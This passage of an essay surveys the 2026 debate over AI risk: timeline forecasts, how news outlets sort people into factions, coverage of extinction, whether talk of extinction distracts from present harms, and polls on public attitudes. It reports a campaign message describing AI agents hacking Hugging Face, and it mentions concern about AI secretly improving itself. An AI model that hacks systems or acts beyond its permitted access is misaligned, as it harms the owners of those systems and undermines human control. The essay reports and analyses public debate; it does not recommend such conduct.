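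Evidence can bear on the first four claims, and by late 2026 it was mixed. METR (November 2026), in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss", calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. That is hard to reconcile with a strict speed limit, at least for now. But the economist Jason Furman (November 2026), in "The AI Boom's Two Engines", called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large", as one would expect if adoption is slow. The last two claims are harder to test. They resemble Price and Connelly's disagreement with the editors of *Nature* over who has the burden of proof. Two people could agree on every probability and still differ about how much to spend on a danger that nobody can measure.

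In the joint article, the authors agreed on more than their titles would suggest. They thought AI would matter at least about as much as the internet, but might still fail at some routine tasks at the end of the decade. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, so training alone could not make AI safe, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They wanted outside audits, more openness from developers, and governments to watch for AI that was improving itself in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed this monitoring even though they doubt that such improvement would go very far. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they had nevertheless warned that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two worldviews, or to understand one while committed to the other.

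A year later, the AI Futures Project had become more confident. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development. Before that, none of them had given more than a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They now gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast depends heavily on whether that estimate is right and whether the speedup will keep growing.

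Dwarkesh Patel also came to expect powerful AI sooner. He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026) he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute that spring gave much later dates for AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Since the superforecasters expected it slightly sooner than the experts, differences over when powerful AI will arrive do not explain why superforecasters have been so much less worried about extinction.

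In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate that Patel published on November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil also expected a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. But Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would set off an explosion of progress and surpass every human expert before 2029. A person can doubt the story in "AI 2027" and still think it likely enough to prepare for.

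## How does the press portray the camps?

Within about two weeks in September 2026, three large news organizations published guides to the sides in the AI dispute, and each divided the field differently. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic in protest, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. Ege Erdil would be hard to place in these guides because he expects full automation to take a long time but takes a much faster outcome seriously.

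### Three guides to one dispute

A guide from the news agency Agence France-Presse, which ran in The Standard and Africanews, described "warring camps" of doomers and accelerationists, with a cautious middle. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorted executives by the speed of AI development they favored (slow down, speed up, in the middle, or "shifted") and politicians by whether they wanted regulation. A guide from the American public radio network NPR, carried by Texas Public Radio, listed six factions: effective accelerationists and the "tech right", the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethics, and AI as a normal technology.

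| | AFP | New York Times | NPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Doomers | Slow down | Effective altruists |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Doomers | Not listed | Effective altruists |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Doomers | Not listed | Safetyists |
| Timnit Gebru | Not listed | Not listed | AI ethics |
| Marc Andreessen | Accelerationists | Speed up | Tech right |

The New York Times, AFP and NPR all put Andreessen with the people who want AI to move fast. They group the others differently, mainly because they use different criteria. The Times sorted executives by how fast they want AI to advance, AFP sorted them largely by how much they fear it, and NPR used a mix of beliefs, politics and occupations.

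"Slow down" describes Amodei well. He wants the capabilities of AI models to grow more slowly, but has said explicitly that this does not mean stopping, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. "Doomer" fits him less well, because he argued in a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. The label also groups him with Yudkowsky, who thinks companies like Amodei's are on course to kill everyone.

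NPR's placement of Yudkowsky and Amodei conflicts with its own definitions. It says effective altruists generally fund safety work, while safetyists do the research and publicly call for regulation. By these definitions both men are safetyists, since Yudkowsky has spent decades writing and campaigning, and Amodei runs a company that studies safety and asks for regulation. Xataka put Yudkowsky with the rationalists rather than the effective altruists, which fits him better because he founded the rationalists' main forum, LessWrong, in 2009.

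Sam Altman of OpenAI is harder to place because his statements have changed over time. AFP put his company in the cautious middle because it talks about AI's dangers while still accelerating. The New York Times listed him as "shifted" and described how his views had changed. In 2023 he signed the statement on extinction and told the Senate that he favored regulating powerful models. By mid-2025 he was arguing that progress would be gradual and manageable, and in September 2026 he agreed with Amodei that development should slow.

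The New York Times also listed Elon Musk as "shifted", which is less convincing. The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* recounts that he called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014, signed the pause letter in 2023 and sided with Amodei in 2026. His stated opinion has hardly changed, though his conduct did when he founded his own AI company.

AFP mentions Yann LeCun at the end of its entry on the accelerationists, as someone who dismisses warnings of existential danger. He does dismiss them, and he has opposed restrictions on AI research, but his reasons differ from the accelerationists'. Andreessen's allies want to speed up development of the AI that companies are already building, whereas LeCun thinks most of those companies are using the wrong method. AFP does not mention his dispute with the industry.

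Gebru appears only in NPR's guide, which describes the ethics camp as wanting society to focus on harms AI already causes. Her writing supports that description. But she also opposes building AGI, which would put her close to Yudkowsky on the New York Times' scale of speed.

The last faction NPR describes, AI as a normal technology, supposedly rejects both utopian and dystopian stories about AI. Arvind Narayanan, who helped name it, told Persuasion that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were researching them; he disagrees more with the predicted timing of these threats than with the concern about them.

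### What the categories hide

The New York Times described "increasingly entrenched rival factions", but that same week some of the people it had put in different groups agreed with each other. Altman and Musk, whom it listed as "shifted", both endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, whom it placed "in the middle", endorsed it with reservations. Even David Sacks, whom all three guides place among those pushing for speed, supported Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to slow down, according to The Straits Times. He objected to their also asking for government regulation.

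The New York Times grouped executives by how fast they think AI should advance and politicians by whether they think governments should regulate it, which are separate questions. It placed Sundar Pichai of Google "in the middle", although he has said for years that AI is too important not to regulate well. It listed John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as a supporter of regulation, although he wants a "light touch". The two men's positions might look similar if both had answered the same question.

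AFP did not distinguish between occupations. Its doomers include Yoshua Bengio, a professor, and Amodei, whose company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The two can give the same warning for different purposes, because Amodei's company would have to follow the rules he is asking for and might gain if those rules hurt its rivals more.

Two of the guides leave out ordinary researchers. The syndicated version of the New York Times guide lists 12 executives and investors and seven politicians. AFP names several scientists, but only ones famous for warning about AI or for dismissing the warnings. Neither guide has a heading for the hopeful but worried researchers who were typical in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, or mentions the argument over whether scaling up language models will work, which matters a great deal to many researchers.

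The guides also make people's opinions look older than they are. AFP reports that Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, but Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, describes him as a defector from the optimists' camp. Readers who knew he had switched sides might ask why, and the answer would be more informative than knowing which side he is on.

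### How the cast has changed

Journalists have drawn up such lists for several years. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, Vox described two camps, ethics and alignment, that "sometimes stridently dislike each other". According to an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project, the ethics camp already complained that the alignment camp neglected present harms. Many people in the alignment camp thought that much of the ethics work at large companies was "glorified public relations". Vox also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a prominent member of the alignment camp, who conceded that some people working on long-term policy ignored or minimized immediate harms.

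The pause letter of March 2023 prompted more articles about the camps. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) came out nine days after the letter. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* followed in April and cautioned that the groups "can be fairly fluid".

In September 2023, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sorted people in the AI debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. The doomsayers feared extinction, the reformers fought present injustices, and the warriors talked about competition with China and national security. Schneier and Sanders suggested identifying each group by its vocabulary, since one spoke of "safety", another of "ethics" or "integrity", and others of security or economics. They saw the dispute as a struggle over who would hold power and who would be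 accountable.

Schneier and Sanders openly sided with the reformers and called the doomsayers' warnings hype. They put Altman with the warriors because he was asking for rules against criminals and terrorists, but he also qualified as a doomsayer because he had signed the statement on extinction four months earlier.

The press counted the ethics camp as one of two camps in 2022 and one of three in 2023, but AFP and the New York Times left it out of their 2026 guides. The accelerationists had replaced it as the safety camp's main opponents. This probably reflects who had influence over the White House more than any change in researchers' beliefs. A reader who started following the subject in 2026 could easily conclude that the only choice was whether to develop AI faster or slower, and would miss the question of what AI should be for.

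The number of camps depends on what the list is for, and even lists of the same length can differ. NPR and Gage's *The AI Factions*, a guide for political organizers, both count six. NPR's populists are on the right, around Steve Bannon, while Gage's "AI populists" come from the progressive movement and care mainly about who has power.

### How often does the news mention extinction?

Guides to the factions are a small part of AI news, and the rest covered extinction less than those guides might suggest. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles that 168 news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out articles that reported negative effects of AI, 16,312 in all, and to sort those effects by kind. An article could count under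 several kinds.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting negative effects |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as job losses and political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as relying too much on AI) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as sexual or violent material) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of these articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk did. Existential risk was somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). It appeared in less than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample.

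These figures are approximate. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 effects by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o put about 15% of the same effects into a plainly wrong category. The team dropped the categories the model handled worst, including the one for power, so the study cannot show how often journalists covered the concentration of power in a few companies. The team also missed most of the articles it was looking for, many of them behind paywalls, and it counted a passing mention of extinction the same as a front-page story about it.

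*Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three American daily newspapers, found that their AI coverage was mostly cautious and focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

The balance may have changed since these samples ended. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described mainstream media as "lit up with horror stories about rogue or ruinous AI". But a gloomy tone is not always specific to AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American outlets told more cautionary stories about AI than outlets elsewhere, but much of the difference disappeared after accounting for how negative their news was overall.

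### Who gets to speak?

For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), 11 trained coders read articles from eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They recorded who offered each interpretation of AI and which of six "frames", or storylines, it belonged to. They found at least one interpretation in 1,588 articles.

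Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, people from business 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and political actors 3.2%. More than a third of the interpretations were about progress, and ethics and morality was the rarest of the six frames. Zai and colleagues repeated the analysis with software, which also found ethics rarest, but many of its other results differed from the human coders'. It classed nearly a third of the voices as political actors because it counted people whom an article merely described as doing something, so the human coders' results are the better guide here.

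The sample ends on November 17, 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release. These newspapers were therefore giving ethics little space even before extinction became a popular subject, which makes it harder to blame the safety camp for crowding ethics out.

Other studies have found that companies strongly influence AI news. In 2018, researchers examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers (*UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry*). Much of the coverage also appears in the business press, with Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider supplying about a quarter of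 the American articles studied in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025).

In *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, the New Protagonist Network examined whom the New York Times cited in its AI reporting from January to March 2024 and concluded that people from the technology industry had a disproportionate influence. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed existing research and judged that Gebru was "largely right" to complain that coverage follows industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. Most of the studies he relied on predate the boom in generative AI.

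None of this shows how often journalists present AI as a fight between camps of researchers. Political communication researchers have a standard category for stories about conflict, but Zai and colleagues did not include it among their six frames, and Allaham and colleagues categorized risks rather than storylines. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* comes closer, reporting that three newspapers portrayed continuing power struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Those groups differ from the ethics and safety camps, and a newspaper can report such a struggle without implying that researchers want different things.

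### Why conflict makes news

Quarrels between famous people attract editors. In 2017, the journalism scholars Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill published a revised list of what makes a story newsworthy, which includes conflict, drama, bad news and the actions of the powerful. A guide to rival AI factions has all four of these elements, which are absent from a survey in which most researchers hold moderate and slightly inconsistent opinions.

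Social media adds to the effect. In 2021, Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden examined 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word about the opposing political side raised the odds that a post would be shared by about 67%. Their data concerned Democrats and Republicans, but AI researchers argue on the same platforms. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic drew 142 million views on X. Axios played down his standing by calling him a "low-level" employee of four months, while NPR gave him more credibility by calling him a whistleblower.

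The camps have their own reasons to emphasize their conflict. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading companies, as Huamani notes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), and that contrast works only if its rivals look careless. Sacks has dismissed calls for more safety as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *AI #189* (October 2026), Mowshowitz accused opponents of the safety camp of attacking anyone connected with it, especially effective altruists, to create "negative polarization", which means getting people to reject an idea because they dislike its supporters. Mowshowitz sympathizes with the safety camp and was guessing at his opponents' motives, but a Defense Department post from September 2026 that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism" is some evidence for the charge.

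Journalists have good reasons to write about camps. The disputes are real, since Andreessen and Yudkowsky could not both get what they want. Readers also need to know who is speaking. If Jensen Huang argues that new AI regulations are unnecessary, it helps to know that his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that most AI runs on. AFP and the New York Times both mention this. Labels can also help readers tell what a speaker means by "safety," which Gage notes differs between factions. Because so much AI news comes from companies, a guide that identifies their interests is better than an article that repeats their announcements.

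This defense is stronger for guides that give a person's job, interests and past statements than for a label that one side invented for the other. NPR notes that people use "AI doomers" derisively, but AFP used "doomers" as a heading for Hinton and Bengio. Earlier researchers had sorted AI news into four narratives, two of which resemble the safety and accelerationist camps. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) instead maps debates over how to frame AI that cut across such narratives. A newspaper could similarly list the main questions and show where each person stands on every one.

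### Do stories about division make readers overestimate it?

In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra had some Americans read news coverage that portrayed the public as deeply divided. Those readers exaggerated the distance between ordinary Democrats and Republicans more than people who had not read it. They also disliked the other party more, even though their own opinions became more moderate.

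The effect on people's own opinions is uncertain. In a 2014 study, Douglas Ahler told some participants what liberals and conservatives actually thought on average, which was less extreme than most people had supposed. Their opinions then became 8% to 13% more moderate. In the other study, learning that others were extreme seemed to have the same effect. But both studies indicate that people overestimate how divided the public is.

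Press coverage may also affect why readers think the camps disagree. Joshua Robison and Kevin Mullinix found in 2016 that American news coverage mostly attributed the gap between the political parties to their values, not to political strategy. If AI coverage does the same, readers will tend to think that researchers want different futures, even when they mainly disagree about what will happen, as in the two-month debate between skeptics and people worried about AI.

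The main result may well carry over to AI, since most people know no AI researchers and have little besides the news to go on, and even language researchers misjudged their own colleagues' views in 2022. But the increase in dislike might not carry over, because most people in these experiments had a party of their own, and few newspaper readers belong to an AI camp. The experiments also concerned ordinary voters, whereas the AI guides describe leaders such as Andreessen and Yudkowsky, who really do disagree profoundly. Readers would be mistaken to assume that other people in the field divide in the same way.

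An experiment could check for that mistake directly. Some participants would read AFP's guide and others an article on an unrelated subject. All of them would then guess how AI researchers answered a question about the best speed for AI progress in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Few of the researchers surveyed chose either extreme.

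## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

One of the ethics camp's main complaints about the safety camp is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from harms that AI is already causing. News coverage is central to this distraction claim, which became prominent in 2023 after the open letters about pausing AI and about extinction.

The claim is strongest as an argument about scarcity. A newspaper has one front page, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a legislature passes few laws about any one technology. People also look to each other to decide what deserves attention, so a story as dramatic as human extinction can take over a whole debate. Joy Buolamwini, who had tested gender-guessing programs with Timnit Gebru, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative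 attention". This could happen even if everyone who warns about extinction is sincere.

Researchers need to test separately whether talk of extinction draws public concern, research money and lawmakers' time away from present harms, because foundations and legislatures do not simply follow public opinion. Such tests can show whether attention moved, but not whether it should have. If AI really might kill everyone, some shift of attention would be sensible rather than a distraction.

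### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test how talk of extinction affects public concern. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

Each participant was in one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate problems, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

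Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this "capability" question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In the second experiment they therefore asked separately about the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened, and in the third they asked all three questions. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings:

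| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 |
| Capability: existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 |
| Capability: immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| Capability: immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood: immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood: immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
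| Impact: immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| Impact: immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

Five of the six ratings of immediate harm rose, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses, all registered in advance, only the first three changes in the table were statistically significant, so the rest could be chance. The one fall, in the impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

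The article's title is still slightly too strong, since a small effect can exist even when a result is not statistically significant. The published coefficients and p-values imply that the third experiment rules out, with 95% confidence, a fall of more than about 0.2 points in either the perceived likelihood or the perceived impact of immediate harms. A simple average of the second and third experiments gives a fall of about 0.16 points in perceived impact. Reading about extinction does not make people forget present harms, though it may make those harms seem a little less serious.

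Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that respondents were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. They thought present harms were more likely, but rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd when one of the two is human extinction, so the impact question may be a poor measure of how serious people think a harm is.

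The experiments also can't show the effect of years of coverage. By 2024 all participants, including the control group, had lived through many months of headlines about extinction. If that coverage had already dulled concern about bias, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature has to choose which ones to prioritize. And Buolamwini objected to people saying that present harms matter less, which is a different message from news that AI might be dangerous.

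A much smaller survey, a student's project for a course on AI safety, looked at support for policies. It asked 82 people about AI safety and biased AI, varying which came first. Those who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other (a correlation of 0.28). Thinking about either issue first did not reduce concern about the other, support for policies to address it or support for funding research on it. People who answered the safety questions first were more supportive of policies against bias, but that could easily be luck. With six independent comparisons, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will look significant even if the order of the questions has no effect.

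### What makes people act

Worry about extinction does not reliably turn into political pressure. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction and did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did list it. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction listed AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. If believing that AI will end humanity barely makes people more interested in AI as a political issue, it is hard to see how that belief could crowd out their other concerns.

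Some campaigners who fear extinction have concluded, for practical reasons, that they should talk about something else. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

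The people who ran this test wanted to mobilize the public. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies and promotes public engagement with AI's risks, and their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail, though the result does support the strategy they recommend. The abstract also overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", when it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

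The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them would get someone to sign a petition. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. A single unpopular line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and three different messages about extinction might have done better.

Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in internet search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 extinction statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that families linked to chatbots. On that evidence, a present harm raised public interest in regulation more than any warning about extinction did.

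The themes may also work in combination. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favor of safety rules worked with all the groups. It began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and this was a search for persuasive messages, but in this story the present harms make the later ones believable. An ethicist could still object to present harms being used as an introduction, particularly if the campaign then asks only for rules about catastrophe.

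### Research money

The charge about money is harder to test, because nobody can know what foundations would have given if the safety camp had kept quiet. In late 2023 an AI governance researcher, closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp, collected the available figures. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without specifying over how long.

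These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding for the ethics camp. They don't rule out a slower loss, since foundations can take many months to decide on a grant. Interest in every aspect of AI was also growing after ChatGPT, so the two charities might have received even more without the letters. Both are advocacy and research groups with famous founders, and their experience may differ from that of a university department applying for public money. Published research gives a broader but static picture. In the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected from 2020 to 2025, the vocabulary of ethics was about as common as that of safety.

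The question was still open in September 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published that month, judged that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential AI governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

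### The attention of lawmakers

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial against talk of doomsday, notes that in 2023 people were discussing existential risk in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and at the president's lectern in the European Parliament. If this talk distracted lawmakers from present harms, laws and policies from that period should neglect those harms.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the main American AI policy of that year, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November is better evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with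 subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organizers said other international bodies and national governments were already handling present harms. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

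The governance researcher also used Google searches from January 2022 on as a rough measure of attention. After accounting for general interest in AI, the researcher found that when searches about existential risk were higher, searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League also tended to be higher, and searches about copyright tended to be lower. Most of the other topics showed no clear relationship. Many other things affect what people search for, so this is weak evidence either way.

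*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examined the distraction claim premise by premise and found it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown. This is good evidence that present harms have not disappeared from view, but it doesn't settle whether they would have received more attention without the talk of extinction. If total attention to AI triples while attention to bias doubles, bias gets more attention but a smaller share of the debate.

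The legislative record since then doesn't show a clear trade-off. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025. Later that year Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That autumn California's governor signed two AI laws within weeks of each other. One requires developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the other requires companies that offer companion chatbots to protect users who express thoughts of suicide. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. But CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported in October that Congress had still not agreed on legislation to limit AI. The ethics camp had no federal law against algorithmic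 discrimination, but there was none before 2023 either, so talk of extinction isn't needed to explain the lack of one.

Arvind Narayanan once argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but has since said that he was wrong. He now thinks it has distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy. He also thinks the ethics and safety coalitions have repeatedly benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. Some people in the safety camp make the opposite complaint to the ethicists'. They say that some politicians associate the word "safety" with arguments about bias and so stop listening before anyone mentions catastrophe.

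### Do companies gain from the change of subject?

Critics can answer that attention is the wrong thing to measure, because a hearing about AI may mention bias and extinction equally often and still end with rules that apply only to systems nobody has built. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda" and hinders regulation of the harms AI is causing now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint from the global South, with one co-author arguing that when wealthy countries describe AI in terms of existential risk, they attract more investment to the digital economy while ignoring the suffering of people it already harms.

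Companies have also argued that talk of extinction is a distraction. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of people's time. A company that wants to release powerful models freely has an obvious reason to make this argument. Some companies gain from talk of extinction and others gain from dismissing it, so companies' interests are no guide to which side is right.

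The warnings have also done little to improve the industry's reputation. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if it slowed them down. The Townhall opinion column *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) accuses Elon Musk of wanting regulation that would hurt competitors, but also calls the industry's warnings a case study in how not to sell a product. Both could be true, since a company may benefit from a rule even if the publicity hurts it.

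The critics have a stronger case about outcomes. After weeks of alarm in September 2026, six leading AI companies and President Trump agreed on voluntary safety principles. These included working with independent auditors, but CNA noted that they stated no consequences for a company that ignored them. That result suits the companies well, but it would have suited them equally well if the alarm had been about discrimination, so the problem may lie more in who writes the rules than in which danger people discuss.

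### Does the public divide as the camps do?

Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that people who fear extinction do not tend to care less about jobs or inequality. The public therefore does not seem to divide as the ethics and safety camps do.

Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, shortly after Dario Amodei had called for slower development. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which add up to 63%. The total was 61% among people who had voted for Trump in 2024 and 72% among those on the left. Asked to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks and continuing it for further benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%, while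 voters on the left preferred a pause by 58% to 28%.

Politico's pollsters asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Support for a pause ranged from about 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Americans were unusually fatalistic. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that an average of 12% across the six countries thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

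*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20. In the poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The same share thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries. On slowing AI down, 55% said it would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. "Serious harm" could mean extinction or mass unemployment, so people from either camp could have agreed with the statement about companies.

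Answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording. Mentioning a "moderate" risk allowed people to express mild concern, and 63% of Americans expressed at least that much. In October, by contrast, a poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked whether there was a "high risk" of several outcomes, and only 33% said so of human extinction. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* breaks down some of the answers by party:

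| Saw a high risk of | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Greater economic inequality | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Democrats were the most worried about all three and Republicans the least. The gap was widest on inequality, which the parties disagree about anyway. Group averages can't prove that the same individuals hold both worries, but they are consistent with the small survey in which people concerned about safety also tended to be concerned about bias. Many people seem to have a general attitude to AI, good or bad, that affects how they see each danger.

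When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more worry about misuse than about AI acting alone. Concern about misuse is not specific to either camp, and it was the most common worry among AI researchers too.

The public does divide over whether to race other countries in AI. Irtafax reports that almost half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. This division is closer to the dispute between accelerationists and everyone else than to the one between the ethics and safety camps. Even so, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported stricter regulation of AI in a larger Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,506 adults in early October. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial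 intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from the same month in which 64% of Americans held that view.

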